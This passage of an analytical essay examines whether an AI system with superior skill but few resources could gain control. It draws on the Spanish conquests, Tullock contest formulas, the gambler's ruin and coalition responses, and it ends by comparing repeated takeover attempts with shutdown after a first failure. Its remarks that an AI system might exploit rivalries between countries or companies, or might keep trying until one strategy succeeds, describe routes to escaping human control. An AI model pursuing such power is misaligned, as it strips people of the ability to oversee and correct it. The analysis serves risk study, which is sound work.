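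Local allies pose a more serious problem. Kokotajlo himself says that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, about fifty for every Spaniard, so the battle for Mexico was much less unequal than a few hundred men against an empire. One of Kokotajlo's readers, drawing on the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, adds that the region's peoples were already hostile to each other and sought allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans, who were at war with the Aztecs, saw themselves as recruiting the Spaniards.

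The cases therefore show that a newcomer can gain most of its resources by joining an existing conflict, but not that skill in battle can offset a shortage of a thousand to one. In that sense, Kokotajlo's account of conquest as diplomacy still holds despite the objection. An AI system might find similar opportunities in rivalries between countries or companies.

Selection bias is another concern, since we remember the expeditions that succeeded. Kokotajlo guesses that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. But three such conquests within about thirty years, all from the same corner of Europe, are unlikely to be due to luck alone. The conquests weren't independent, though, because Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example.

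The Spaniards won militarily long before they had full control. For years they ruled through local elites and existing tribute systems, and according to the same reader, the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

### Keeping intelligence and power apart

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger lies in power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and that greater intelligence need not bring it. People decide which accounts, machines and permissions an AI system gets, so they can limit its power even while its abilities grow. Barak and Edelman support the distinction with their estimate that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution. Better tools and accumulated knowledge drove that growth, while human brains stayed much the same as those of hunter-gatherers.

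Tullock's formula leads to the same conclusion in the extreme case. If skill multiplies resources, a side with no resources has no chance, however skilled it is. But a system has to have some resources to be useful, and the gambler's ruin suggests that a small amount may be enough. A side with one unit out of 100 and a 400-point Elo lead ends up with all 100 units 90% of the time, provided its rival can't use its greater wealth to win individual contests.

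Companies also have reasons to hand over more than one unit. A firm that lets an AI system spend money without asking may move faster than a firm that checks every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works only if rules or liability make such checks worthwhile for every firm.

### What opponents do about it

Opponents can respond to a skilled rival by joining forces. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, found that formulas like Tullock's depend on the assumption that the odds between two contestants stay the same whoever else takes part. In a real conflict, a third party may pick a side. Suppose a leader has an effective strength of 10 and faces ten rivals with a strength of 3 each. If the exponent m is 1, the leader has a 25% chance of winning whether or not the rivals combine. If m is 2, the leader wins 53% of the time when the rivals fight separately, but only 10% when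 they combine.

Rivals can also acquire the same skill. Japan, facing Western warships in the 1850s, adopted Western industry and military methods and kept its independence. In the gambler's ruin, if the rival learns enough after 100 contests to make the rest even, the skilled side will have about 20 units on average at that point. In even contests, its chance of ending with everything equals its share, so it wins about 20% of the time instead of 87%. A lead in skill must therefore last for many contests to decide the outcome, and the full process takes about 770 on average.

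Copying may not be enough if attack and defence need different skills. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one model may help attackers find flaws in software while another helps defenders repair them, and these skills may improve at different rates.

Losers who still hold most of the resources can change the rules. Casinos ban players who count cards, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had beaten nearly all of its competitors. A rival could also raise the stakes. Switching from one-unit to ten-unit contests at the start cuts the skilled side's chance of winning everything from 87% to 21%, but if the rival waits until the skilled side holds half of the resources, that chance is still 73%. Slow accumulation gives opponents hundreds of contests to notice what is happening, but their response gets weaker the longer they wait.

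Some contests end with no winner. Jia and colleagues describe a formula that includes draws:

p = x / (s + x + y)

Here x and y are the two sides' effective strengths, and a larger s makes a draw more likely. If x is 10, y is 1 and s is 11, the stronger side wins 45% of the time, loses 5% and draws 50%. It is therefore unlikely to lose, but it can't rely on taking control.

A contest for irreversible control differs from all of these because one success ends the series. One of Barak and Edelman's readers objects that an AI system would need to find only one strategy that people can't counter. Whether this objection matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success and failures have no consequences, the system has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If people notice the first failure and shut the system down,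 its overall chance is still 1%.
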